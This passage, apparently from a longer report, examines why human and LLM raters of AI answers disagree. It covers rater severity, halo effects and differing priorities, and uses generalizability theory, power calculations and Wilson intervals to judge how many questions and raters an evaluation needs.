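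The same calculation predicts about 0.38 for verbosity, a little below the actual 0.44, so annotators' verbosity ratings were probably at least as close together, in points, as their correctness ratings. The calculation is approximate because its standard deviations come from the published ratings, which are filtered averages. Annotators who agree on how wordy an answer is may still disagree on how wordy it should be, which is what matters for a verdict.

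Wang and colleagues also raised their agreement figures between the first ratings and the final dataset. Kappa, weighted to penalise large differences more than small ones, rose from 0.472 to 0.793 for correctness, from 0.342 to 0.548 for verbosity and from 0.169 to 0.428 for coherence.

Part of the rise came from clearer guidelines, which annotators should interpret more consistently. The rest came from selecting which ratings to keep. Up to five annotators rated each answer, and the project kept the three ratings that agreed most. It also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others and dropped answers whose helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. It discarded about half the ratings in total.

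Selecting raters this way removes both careless people and people with unusual priorities. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate a single annotator's reliability for helpfulness as 0.48 across all raters and 0.78 across the three whose ratings the project kept. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can differ because of personal preference. Discarding disagreement may still make sense when the aim is a clean training signal, but it makes users seem to agree more than they do.

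### Harsh and lenient raters

Differences in raters' severity can account for a large share of the variation. In another part of the L2-Bench study, 221 practitioners from 45 countries rated the realism of the benchmark's tasks and the adequacy of its scoring criteria. Stable differences in severity made up 27% to 33% of the variance, though these figures may not apply to ratings of AI answers.

Edgell and colleagues take the differences in severity as a sign that practitioners use different theories of teaching. Severity alone doesn't show that, because a rater who marks every task one point lower still ranks them in the same order. Different theories should lead raters to prefer different tasks.

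Rater severity distorts results most when raters see different answers. Each L2-Bench item had only about three raters, so an item could look poor because all three were harsh. If every rater judges every system, severity cancels out when the systems are compared with each other, but a harsh panel can still push a good system below a fixed floor of 0.70.

### The halo effect

Unlike severity, which affects all answers equally, the halo effect varies from answer to answer. A rater's overall impression of an answer influences their rating of it on every criterion. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. The halo effect may explain why Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers rated a text as less factual when it was paired with the wrong request.

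Through the halo effect, a rater's priorities can influence ratings that are supposed to be free of them. Someone who dislikes long answers may mark Thorough down for accuracy as well as concision. An evaluator who then weights the criteria equally will count that dislike twice.

A high correlation between criteria can arise without a halo effect. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94, up from 0.85 in the first HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual quality mattered more once nearly all the answers were coherent. A halo effect could also produce this figure, and so could the broad definition of correctness, which includes most of what makes an answer helpful.

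An experiment can provide better evidence by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the ratings move. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a language model rated business models, and adding a sentence saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed the business model shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. The test is imperfect because an experienced investor's backing could be weak evidence that a business model is good. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) takes a statistical approach. It models essay ratings using rater severity and essay quality, looks for a halo in what the model leaves unexplained, and compares LLM judges with trained human raters.

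The usual remedy is to judge one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does with LLM judges. People could rate every answer for accuracy before rating any for completeness. Giving each criterion to a different person would be safer, but it would cost more, and nobody could then compare one person's ratings on all the criteria with that person's overall preference.

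### Experts in the ScholarQA-CS2 study

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement among specialists while testing ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that search scientific papers and write long reports. An LLM judge scores each report on recall (the share of required points it covers), relevance (the share of paragraphs that address the question) and two measures of whether its citations support its claims. Recall is a form of completeness, and relevance is close to concision. The benchmark's score is the unweighted average of the four.

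Five annotators, four of them with doctorates, compared reports on 200 computer science questions. For each question, an annotator read reports by three of six systems and ranked them, with ties allowed. Reading and ranking took 45 to 50 minutes per question. Each ranking produces three pairwise judgments, so the study covered 600 pairs. Two annotators judged each pair.

The two annotators agreed on 55.0% of pairs. If wins, losses and ties were equally common, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa about 0.3. Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers treated ties. When one annotator chose a winner and the other called a tie, they counted it as a full disagreement. They report that half credit for such pairs raises agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right as described, because half credit would raise agreement only to 77.5% even if every disagreement involved a tie. The correct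 figure is unclear, but ties seem to account for much of the disagreement.

How researchers handle ties can change agreement figures this much in other studies too. *Style Over Substance* (2023) discusses an earlier study in which language models and crowdworkers agreed about 80% of the time excluding ties and inconsistent ratings, and about 60% including them.

Hwang and colleagues also compared the benchmark with the annotators' preferences using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. Tau was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for individual answers. Averaging over many answers cancels out some of the mistakes, so a benchmark can be better at ranking systems than at choosing between two answers.

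The figure for systems rose to 0.70 when the researchers left out Elicit, which the benchmark ranked second and the annotators ranked fifth. The two final rankings disagree about four of the 15 pairs of systems, and three of those four pairs include Elicit. The researchers suspect that converting all reports to one format made Elicit's less appealing. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and with only six systems, a single one can change the figure a lot.

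#### What each expert valued

In two smaller rounds, the experts also rated the reports on each criterion. In the first, four experts each took five questions in or near their own fields (20 questions, 60 pairs). In the second, all five experts each wrote five questions on topics they knew very well (25 questions, 75 pairs). The table shows how often their judgments agreed with the LLM judge's.

| What the expert judged | Questions near the expert's field | The expert's own questions |
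|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Recall | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The experts' overall preferences followed different criteria. One expert's preferences most closely matched their own ratings for relevance and recall, while another's most closely matched their ratings for citation recall and relevance. Hwang and colleagues conclude that inconsistencies between experts often reflect different notions of quality rather than random noise. That is plausible, but each expert's pattern comes from at most ten questions, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

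The researchers also conclude that the LLM judge agrees less with deep experts than with people who know the field more generally, but the evidence is weak. The gap in overall preference is 7.7 points, and its standard error would be about 8 points even if every pair were independent. Pairs are not independent when three of them come from the same question. The evidence is also weak for relevance, where deep experts agreed with the judge more often. The two rounds also differed in who took part, who wrote the questions and which systems the experts compared.

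In a follow-up, the researchers went back to 151 passages where an expert and the judge had disagreed about relevance, and asked the expert to keep the original answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Experts kept their answers only 15% to 17% of the time. They were more likely to switch on questions near their field, which suggests their original answers were mistakes. On their own questions they more often called the difference subjective, which suggests different readings or priorities, though some may have chosen "subjective" to avoid admitting a mistake.

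Another follow-up found simpler causes of disagreement. In the original rounds, experts chose which claims to check, and the judge didn't always check the same ones. When 15 researchers checked the same claims as the judge, agreement rose to 69% for citation recall and 75% for citation precision. When the researchers and the judge disagreed about whether a claim was fully supported, the judge was more lenient 85% of the time, which looks like a difference in severity.

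Agreement also depended on which systems were being compared. Annotators agreed on 73.1% of pairs when they compared the best system with the worst, and on 55.3% when they compared the top two.

### Averaging raters or reporting groups

Averaging is the right response to raters' slips, and it also works for differences in how harshly they score if everybody rates every system. When raters have different priorities, the average may not describe any of them. Suppose half the people reading the three invented systems' answers are patients, who give accuracy a weight of 0.3, completeness 0.6 and concision 0.1. The other half are busy clinicians, who give accuracy the same weight but swap the other two.

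| System | Patients | Clinicians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.600 | 0.850 | 0.725 |
| Thorough | 0.840 | 0.590 | 0.715 |
| Balanced | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.695 |

The average makes Terse and Thorough look almost equal, although each group sees a gap of about 0.25. It also makes the winner depend on recruitment, because Thorough comes first once patients make up more than 52% of the raters. Adding raters would only give a more precise average across the groups.

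*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues) objects to indiscriminate averaging for a similar reason, and it links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. *ACORN* (2024) argues that disagreement on subjective tasks can reflect real differences of opinion. It also tests whether an LLM judge's ratings follow the majority, by replacing a random human rater with the model and recalculating the agreement. If agreement rises, the model's ratings are following the majority.

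An LLM judge could instead give a separate verdict for each group, if it can use a description of what the group wants. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, gave models profiles of users' values and preferred styles, including whether each user liked long or short answers. The best model picked the answer that suited the user 42% of the time without a profile and about 75% of the time with a full one. With only the relevant facts about the user, it did so more than 99% of the time, but the researchers had kept only conversations that another model judged perfectly when given just those facts. Newer models would probably do better with a full profile.

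If an evaluator reports ratings by group, the groups should come from something known in advance, such as whether the rater is a patient or a clinician. An evaluator who divides five raters into groups after seeing their ratings will almost always find differences. Careless work can also be excused as a difference in priorities, because a rater who never checks facts will look like someone who doesn't care about accuracy. When two raters disagree about whether a statement is true, the evaluator should usually find out who is right before treating it as a difference of opinion.

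### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most direct test for slips is to have the same people rate some of the same answers again. If slips were the only cause of disagreement, people would disagree with themselves as often as with each other. In Callison-Burch and colleagues' study of machine translation, judges were often inconsistent with themselves about adequacy, but they agreed with each other even less. So they made many slips but also differed in some more lasting way. Remembering their first ratings may have made them more consistent with themselves, which would make that lasting difference look larger than it was.

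*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two AI answers were in form and in meaning, then repeat ratings after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 18 of 24 cases for form and 19 of 24 for meaning, and were never more than one point off. Different annotators agreed less about meaning than about form. If mistakes caused this, annotators should also have been less consistent with themselves about meaning, and they weren't. With only 24 repeats, this is suggestive at best.

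Repeat ratings can't show whether a lasting difference comes from severity, readings or weights. An evaluator can check severity by comparing raters' averages, and readings by having everyone rate a few examples with agreed answers. For weights, an evaluator can ask raters what matters to them, but the answers may not predict much. Before talking to any language model, Kirk and colleagues' 1,500 participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89. After each conversation, participants rated the reasons for their choice of model, and these ratings correlated only weakly with the importance ratings.

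Kirk and colleagues note that the task may have weakened those correlations. Asking about each quality separately also lets people rate every quality as important. Because the researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, participants rarely had to choose between a short answer and a complete one.

An evaluator could test a rater's priorities by writing two true answers to the same question, one with five of eight useful points in 100 words and the other with all eight in 300, and asking which is better. Changing the length of the longer answer until the rater switches would show how many extra words the rater will accept for the other three points. To include accuracy, the evaluator could add a false statement to one answer and point it out, so that no rater's choice depends on having missed it.

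Repeating some of the choices a few weeks later would show whether the disagreement is error or a difference in priorities. If each person's switching point stays about the same but patients and clinicians switch at different lengths, the two groups need separate verdicts. If switching points vary as much within one person as between people, the evaluator can average them.

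## How many questions and raters a combined score needs

Averaging cancels out chance differences only if there are enough ratings. Terse leads Thorough by 0.017 on the equal-weight mean, which comes from 20 questions and three raters. Other questions or raters would have produced a different gap, and we can calculate how different using generalizability theory.

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues gave the defining account of generalizability theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus a single error. Cronbach's group split the error by source so that an investigator can see which source is worth reducing.

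In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) explains the method with an invented writing test. People write essays on several prompts, and the same raters mark every essay. Prompts and raters are "facets", meaning conditions of the test that could have been different. The investigator first runs a generalizability study (G study) to estimate the variance components, which are the amounts of variation that come from each source and each combination of sources.

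| Source | Component | Equivalent for AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 0.25 | Some systems are better than others |
| Prompts | 0.06 | Some questions are harder |
| Raters | 0.02 | Some raters are harsher |
| Writers and prompts | 0.15 | Systems do relatively well on different questions |
| Writers and raters | 0.04 | Raters put the systems in different orders |
| Prompts and raters | 0.00 | Raters are harsh on different questions |
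| Everything else | 0.12 | Slips and reactions to single answers |

A decision study (D study) then predicts the error of any planned design by dividing each component by the number of prompts, the number of raters, or the product of the two. With three prompts and two raters, the error in ranking the writers is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09. The reliability, which Brennan calls the generalizability coefficient, is the real variation divided by the real variation plus error, or 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74.

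Hard prompts and harsh raters can lower a good writer's score below a pass mark without changing the ranking. For a pass mark or a floor, the investigator therefore also includes the variance components for prompts and raters in the error. The error rises to 0.12 and the coefficient falls to 0.68.

### The error in a gap between two systems

If every rater scores every system's answer to every question, difficulty and harshness cancel out of the comparison. Three components remain:

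- V(sq), because systems do relatively well on different questions
- V(sr), because raters have lasting differences over which system is better
- V(sqr), which covers everything else, including slips

With Q questions and R raters, the error variance of the gap between two systems is

2 × [V(sq)/Q + V(sr)/R + V(sqr)/(Q × R)]

The 2 is there because both systems' scores contain error. The square root of the result is the standard error of the gap.

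Suppose a pilot study of the equal-weight mean gives components of 0.04, 0.005 and 0.06. With 20 questions and three raters, the formula gives 2 × (0.002 + 0.00167 + 0.001) = 0.0093, and the standard error is 0.097. The table shows the effect of a larger study.

| Questions | Raters | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 0.097 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.063 |
| Unlimited | 3 | 0.058 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.038 |

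Using ten times as many questions removes only about a third of the error. With three raters, the standard error cannot fall below 0.058, because adding questions provides no information about what other raters would have preferred.

Terse's lead of 0.017 is less than a fifth of the standard error in the original design. Even if that were the true lead, Thorough would still come out ahead in 43% of repeats with new questions and new raters. For an 80% chance of detecting such a small gap, the evaluator would need more than 280 raters even with unlimited questions, and more than 2,200 questions even with unlimited raters. Few buyers would pay for that, and a gap that small probably wouldn't matter to them.

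### Dividing the ratings between questions and raters

The evaluator usually has a budget for a certain number of ratings. If that number is fixed, so is Q × R, and the last term in the formula doesn't change. A little calculus shows that the error is smallest when

Q/R = V(sq)/V(sr)

In the example this ratio is 0.04/0.005, so there should be eight questions for every rater. With 600 ratings per system on each criterion, 60 questions and 10 raters give a standard error of 0.050. This is lower than with 200 questions and three raters (0.063) or 20 questions and 30 raters (0.067). With 60 ratings, the original 20 questions and three raters are close to the best split.

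In educational testing, the number of questions often affects reliability far more than the number of raters. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* describes a real test in which the variance component for the interaction between people and tasks was 0.493, and the one for people and raters was 0.000. Ten tasks with one rater had a reliability of 0.82, while five tasks with three raters had a reliability of only 0.73, even though they required 15 ratings per person instead of 10.

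Different raters can score different questions. Suppose the evaluator with 200 questions hires 30 raters in groups of three and gives each group a different 20 questions. Each system still gets 600 ratings on each criterion, but V(sr) is divided by 30 instead of 3, and the standard error falls from 0.063 to 0.031. Every rater must still score all the systems on the questions they receive, so that harshness cancels out. Recruiting and training 30 people costs more than keeping three.

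### Which questions and raters the verdict covers

These calculations treat the questions and raters as samples from a larger pool. An evaluator may instead care only about the questions used. In *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003), treating the prompts in the writing example as fixed raises the reliability from 0.74 to 0.88 with the same ratings, because a writer's particular success on those three prompts then counts as ability instead of error.

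For Terse and Thorough, treating the 20 questions as fixed removes V(sq) from the formula and lowers the standard error from 0.097 to 0.073. This is valid if users will ask only those 20 questions, but a hospital whose staff will ask others needs to use 0.097.

NIST's *New Report* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI benchmarks. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is that on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models that NIST tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators often report one average without saying which of the two they mean.

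Other facets may also matter. A system can answer the same question differently when asked again, and an LLM judge's score can change with the wording of its instructions. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crosses patients with models, prompt templates, formats and views, which gives 31 components to estimate.

Reliability also falls when the things being compared hardly differ, as may have happened with coherence in HelpSteer2. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) studied how many brands language models name when asked the same question repeatedly. With five runs of each question, reliability was 0.96 across 250 distinct questions. It was only 0.27 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52) across five versions of one question about gifts, which produce similar counts.

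Żatuchin first recommended fixed numbers of runs, but withdrew that recommendation because it rested on synthetic data. Żatuchin now recommends running a pilot and setting the number of runs at four times the residual variance divided by the variance between queries, which gives a reliability of 0.80.

A leaderboard can look more reliable for the same reason. In the invented example, if the real variance between systems' combined scores is 0.01, the reliability with 20 questions and three raters is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0047), or 0.68. If the evaluator adds several very good and very bad systems and the variance rises to 0.04, the reliability becomes 0.90, but the standard error of the gap between Terse and Thorough is still 0.097. Brennan recommends reporting error variances alongside coefficients, and the standard error is more useful for choosing between two systems.

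### Why a combined score can be less reliable than its parts

The reliability of a combined score depends on how its criteria are related. Suppose accuracy, concision and completeness each have a true variance of 0.04 between systems and an error variance of 0.02. Each criterion then has a reliability of 0.04/0.06, or 0.67. Suppose also that errors on each criterion are independent of errors on the others.

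The error variance of the sum is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. The true variance of the sum is the three criteria's true variances added together, plus twice the covariance of each pair. Here, each covariance is 0.04 times the correlation between the two criteria's true scores.

| Correlations between true scores | True variance of the sum | Reliability of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs +0.6 | 0.12 + 6 × 0.024 = 0.264 | 0.81 |
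| All three pairs 0 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| One pair −0.6, the others 0 | 0.12 − 2 × 0.024 = 0.072 | 0.55 |

Averaging the three scores instead of summing them doesn't change the composite's reliability, because dividing by three shrinks the true variance and the error variance by the same factor. When the criteria rise and fall together, the real differences between systems add up faster than the errors, so the composite is more reliable than any single criterion. When two criteria conflict, the composite loses reliability because the real differences partly cancel out while the errors remain.

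The halo effect lowers reliability further. If a rater's general impression makes the errors on every pair of criteria correlate at +0.5, the error variance of the sum doubles to 0.12, and the reliability in the last row falls to 0.38.

The gaps between Terse and Thorough on each criterion are much larger than the 0.017 gap between their mean scores. If the three criteria have independent errors of the same size, the standard error of a gap on one criterion is √3 times that of the mean, or about 0.167. Thorough's lead of 0.55 on completeness is then more than three standard errors, Terse's lead of 0.45 on concision is 2.7, and Terse's lead of 0.15 on accuracy is less than one. Twenty questions and three raters are therefore enough to establish that Thorough is more complete and Terse more concise, but not which is more accurate or better overall.

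Leaving concision out would make the total more reliable, but this is a poor reason to do it, because the total would no longer measure what the evaluator set out to measure.

### Essays scored by people and language models

In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) analyze scores for texts that 30 American college students wrote in Chinese. Each student wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained people and seven language models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6, both overall and separately for task completion, delivery and language use.

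The researchers used multivariate generalizability theory, which estimates how true scores on the parts of a composite, here stories and emails, vary together. The reliabilities below are for two texts of each kind and two raters.

| Score | Human raters | AI raters |
|---|---|---|
| Stories only | 0.755 | 0.646 |
| Emails only | 0.719 | 0.514 |
| Stories and emails combined | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Students who wrote good stories also tended to write good emails. The variance components from the human ratings imply a correlation of about +0.8 between the true scores for stories and emails, so the combined score is more reliable than either score alone.

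The AI raters differed less in harshness than the human raters did. For stories, the variance component for raters was 0.036 among the models and 0.091 among the people. But the models agreed less about which students had written well. The leftover variance, which includes those disagreements, was 0.311 for the models and 0.068 for the people. Raters can be equally strict on average and still produce less reliable rankings.

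Song, Lee and Jiao also calculated the usual inter-rater coefficient, the average correlation between two raters who score the same texts. For emails, it was 0.85 among the human raters and 0.651 among the models. This coefficient treats the task as fixed. When the researchers allowed for students doing better or worse on another email task, the reliability of a single rater's score for a single email was only 0.535 for the human raters and 0.289 for the models. So even if two raters of AI answers agree closely on one set of questions, the systems may rank differently on other questions.

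More raters did not always help. For emails, adding a second model to one person and one model made the composite less reliable. The composite weighted every rater equally, so the second model cut the person's weight from a half to a third and gave more weight to the models, which were less reliable. Keeping the person's weight at a half would have avoided the drop in reliability.

The study's figures for human raters are rough because it had only two, which is too few to show much about how raters in general vary. The models are also old, so newer ones might do better.

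### A small rater variance beside a large residual

Some studies report variance components and draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B wrote code in SAS, a statistics package, for 207 tasks. Nine raters worked in groups of three. One group scored five criteria for the code, another scored two for whether it ran, and the last scored three for the output. Every answer got three ratings on each of the ten criteria, for a total of 18,630.

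The researchers fitted a statistical model with terms for the language model, the criterion and the rater. The variance between raters was 0.0014 and the residual variance was 2.8027. They concluded that there was "a high level of consistency among the raters".

The rater variance in this model measures only differences in average harshness. Suppose one rater gives two programs 5 and 1, and another gives the same programs 1 and 5. Both raters average 3, so the rater variance is zero and their disagreement goes into the residual.

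The residual would have been large even if all three raters in a group had agreed on every mark. The model has no term for the task, so the residual also includes the difference between a program that ran perfectly and one that crashed. Such differences made the ratings vary a great deal, with average marks of 94% for the quality of the code but only 52% for the output. The comparison of 0.0014 with 2.80 therefore can't distinguish perfect agreement between raters from none.

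The researchers could have used the ratings to answer the question. The three raters in each group scored the same answers, so the statistical model could have included terms for each answer and for each rater's reactions to particular tasks and systems. Even then, the figures would probably have overstated agreement, because quality controllers reviewed the scores and resolved inconsistencies before the analysis.

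The missing terms also affected the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. On the total out of 50, GPT-4 led by 0.61, with a 95% interval from −1.59 to 2.73, so the gap was not significant. In the statistical model of individual ratings, the same gap, 0.061 points per criterion, was significant. The standard error was less than a third as large because the model treated all 18,630 ratings as independent. They are not independent, because each answer received 30 of them, and a program that crashes gets low marks from several raters on several criteria.

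The interval for the total may be too wide, because it is about as wide as it would be if each language model had done different tasks. Comparing the models task by task would have removed the effect of task difficulty.

The study also includes a real case of criteria cancelling out. Compared with GPT-3.5, Llama scored 0.45 points higher on the correctness of its output and 0.86 lower on the conciseness of its code, partly because it often offered several solutions. Both differences were significant, but the totals differed by only 0.12 out of 50.

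### The chance of detecting a real difference

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if there really is one. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If power is low, a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two systems are equally good.

Earlier surveys found that human evaluations were usually too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a leading 2019 conference on language processing. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. Simulations based on several large datasets indicated that an evaluation with 100 items and three raters would usually detect a gap only if it was at least about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when ratings varied relatively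 little, detecting a gap of 0.05 with 100 items took at least ten ratings per item.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, found the same problem in studies of summaries, which typically used 50 to 100 examples. When two systems were close, a study with 100 examples had a statistical power of about 0.20, and one with 500 had about 0.50. TREC's organisers had found similar margins of error with 50 questions almost twenty years earlier.

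Low power also makes significant results misleading. With a standard error of 0.097, a gap must reach about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level. If Terse's true lead is 0.017, any significant result will exaggerate the gap at least elevenfold, and about three in ten significant results will wrongly put Thorough ahead.

For votes between two answers, the required number has a simple formula. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives it as

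n ≈ 2.63/δ²

where δ is the difference between the true win rate and 50%. This gives a power of 90% at the 5% level. The 2.63 comes from the fact that a single vote has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the standard error of a win rate is 0.5/√n, and δ has to be about 3.24 standard errors. A system that wins 56% of votes needs 0.06² in the formula, or about 731 votes. At 52%, the number rises to more than 6,500.

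Lee found that 17.6% of model pairs on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes had a win rate within ten percentage points of 50%. The formula requires at least 263 votes for such a pair, and many more for the closest ones. Lee also proves that carefully choosing which kinds of question get the votes can't make up for having too few, unless the difference between the systems is concentrated in a few kinds of question.

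Lee advises evaluators to estimate δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, which is risky when systems are close. A win rate of 56% in 50 votes has a standard error of 7 points, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 65%, and the formula would give a required number of votes anywhere from about 120 to unlimited. It is safer to decide in advance what gap would matter to the buyer and plan for that.

The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. If 731 votes come from ten people, each person's preferences affect about 73 of them, so the real statistical power is lower than the formula gives.

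### Raters who judge many items

Two recent simulation studies recommend far more raters than most evaluations use. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) examines seven datasets, most of them about toxic or abusive language. For one measure of error, the design that reached significance with the fewest ratings had 50 or 100 per item in six of the seven datasets, and between 500 and 10,000 in total.

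Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, point out that earlier work of this kind treated the ratings of each item as independent of the ratings of other items. In practice, one person rates many items and carries the same habits from one to the next. The researchers used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. They created thousands of artificial datasets in two ways:

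- They drew conversations at random, then drew new raters separately for each conversation.
- They drew conversations at random, then drew one set of raters and used those people's ratings for every conversation.

Only using a single set of raters preserves the raters' habits. In each artificial dataset, the researchers compared two simulated models. Both imitated the human ratings, but the researchers randomly changed 30% of one model's responses. A sound test should show that the altered model is worse.

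When the researchers kept the same raters across conversations, the best way to divide 1,000 ratings changed from 25 conversations with 40 raters each to 10 conversations with 100 raters each. This result was on one measure, the average error in the predicted distribution of ratings. The change fits the formula for the gap between two systems. Extra questions don't average away a rater's lasting preferences, so as those preferences become more important, the evaluator should use more raters and fewer questions.

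On a dataset of social media comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, the best number on that measure rose from 9 to 20. The total ratings needed doubled for some measures and rose fivefold for others.

The figure of 100 was the largest the researchers tried, so the best number could be higher, and 100 isn't a general recommendation. The best number for DICES didn't change on five of the seven measures with results from both methods. The simulated models also had to reproduce the whole spread of human opinion, which takes many ratings per item to measure. When the researchers reduced each comment to its most common label and scored the models' accuracy, the cheapest design needed only one rater per comment.

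This is why the advice differs from Brennan's, whose examples favour more questions. An evaluator comparing systems' average scores should estimate V(sq) and V(sr) in a pilot and use their ratio. An evaluator studying how opinions of an answer are distributed needs many raters for each answer, however many questions there are.

### Intervals for small evaluations

The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the 1.96 when the sample is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on 80,000 artificial datasets of right-or-wrong answers, each with 3 to 100 questions. The intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, they contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates how much the average varies by resampling the data at random,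 also did badly with small samples.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. If a system gets a share p of n questions right, and z is 1.96, the interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose a system gets 18 of 20 questions right. The usual interval for its accuracy runs from 0.77 to 1.03, but accuracy can't exceed 1. The Wilson interval runs from 0.70 to 0.97. If the system gets all 20 right, the usual interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1.

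A Bayesian interval works about as well. It starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely, then updates on the answers. The main test drew the true accuracies from this same flat distribution, which somewhat favoured the method. In tests with other distributions, the Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the usual interval and often did better.

They also advise comparing two systems question by question when both answered the same questions, because this cancels out the questions' difficulty. For an F1 score calculated from total counts across a dataset, they recommend a Bayesian interval, because that score isn't an average of separate results.

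Precision and recall need extra care because a system that misunderstands a question will get many claims wrong at once. If a checker labels 30 claims in each of 20 answers, the 600 labels are therefore not 600 independent results. Bowyer and colleagues found that when questions came in related groups, uncertainty intervals that ignored the groups were too narrow. Even the standard correction for grouping failed in small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the groups worked at every sample size.

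The Wilson formula doesn't apply to ratings on a five-point scale or to a weighted mean of them. An evaluator can instead average the raters' scores, take the difference between two systems on each question, and use Student's t distribution to calculate a confidence interval for the mean difference. With 20 questions, a 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors on each side of the mean difference instead of 1.96. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of raters.

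To account for variation between both items and raters, Card and colleagues recommend a mixed model, a regression with a separate term for each. The pilot study used to estimate these variances must not be too small. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) describes a useful check in which one generates artificial data with the same numbers of models and measuring instruments but no real instrument effect, then sees how large an effect the method still estimates.

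Three raters are too few to estimate how much raters vary. If their differences follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the variance between raters runs from about a quarter of the estimate to nearly 40 times the estimate. With ten raters, it runs from about half the estimate to a little over three times the estimate.

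## What small evaluations have been used to claim

Van Veen and colleagues compared GPT-4's clinical summaries with medical experts' in a study later published in *Nature Medicine*. Their headline result was that physicians preferred the model's summary in 36% of cases, preferred the expert's in 19% and found the two equivalent in 45%. The physicians compared each pair on completeness, accuracy and concision, but were not asked which summary was better overall. The percentages appear to pool the three comparisons, although they look like an overall verdict.

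Five physicians judged 100 pairs of summaries for each of three tasks, giving 1,500 ratings per criterion and 4,500 in total, from only 300 pairs. A chart in the paper plots the ratings for each criterion separately, but the headline gives a single set of percentages, so a "case" is probably one physician's rating of one pair on one criterion.

Pooling the ratings amounts to a compensatory rule with equal weights, because a preference for the expert on accuracy counts the same as a preference for GPT-4 on concision. Pooling also hides how often one summary was at least as good as the other on all three criteria. For GPT-4's summary, this was 81% of the time if the expert's wins all fell on the same comparisons, but only 43% if no comparison had more than one such win.

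The abstract adds the ties to the model's wins and reports that GPT-4's summaries were equivalent or superior in a majority of cases. The figure is 81%, but counted the same way, the experts' summaries were also equivalent or superior in a majority of cases (64%). Elsewhere the paper calls the ties "non-inferior", meaning only that a physician picked the middle of the scale. In a clinical trial, the term means that the data rule out a treatment being worse by more than a margin chosen in advance.

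### Which rules would reverse the result

The study's appendix gives average scores by task and criterion. They run from −10 to 10, and a positive score favours GPT-4.

| Task | Completeness | Accuracy | Concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Patients' questions | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Progress notes | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All tasks | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

GPT-4 leads on every criterion across all tasks, so it would beat the experts on average under any set of positive weights. But completeness accounts for about two-thirds of its lead when the criteria are weighted equally, and its advantage in accuracy on progress notes was not significant.

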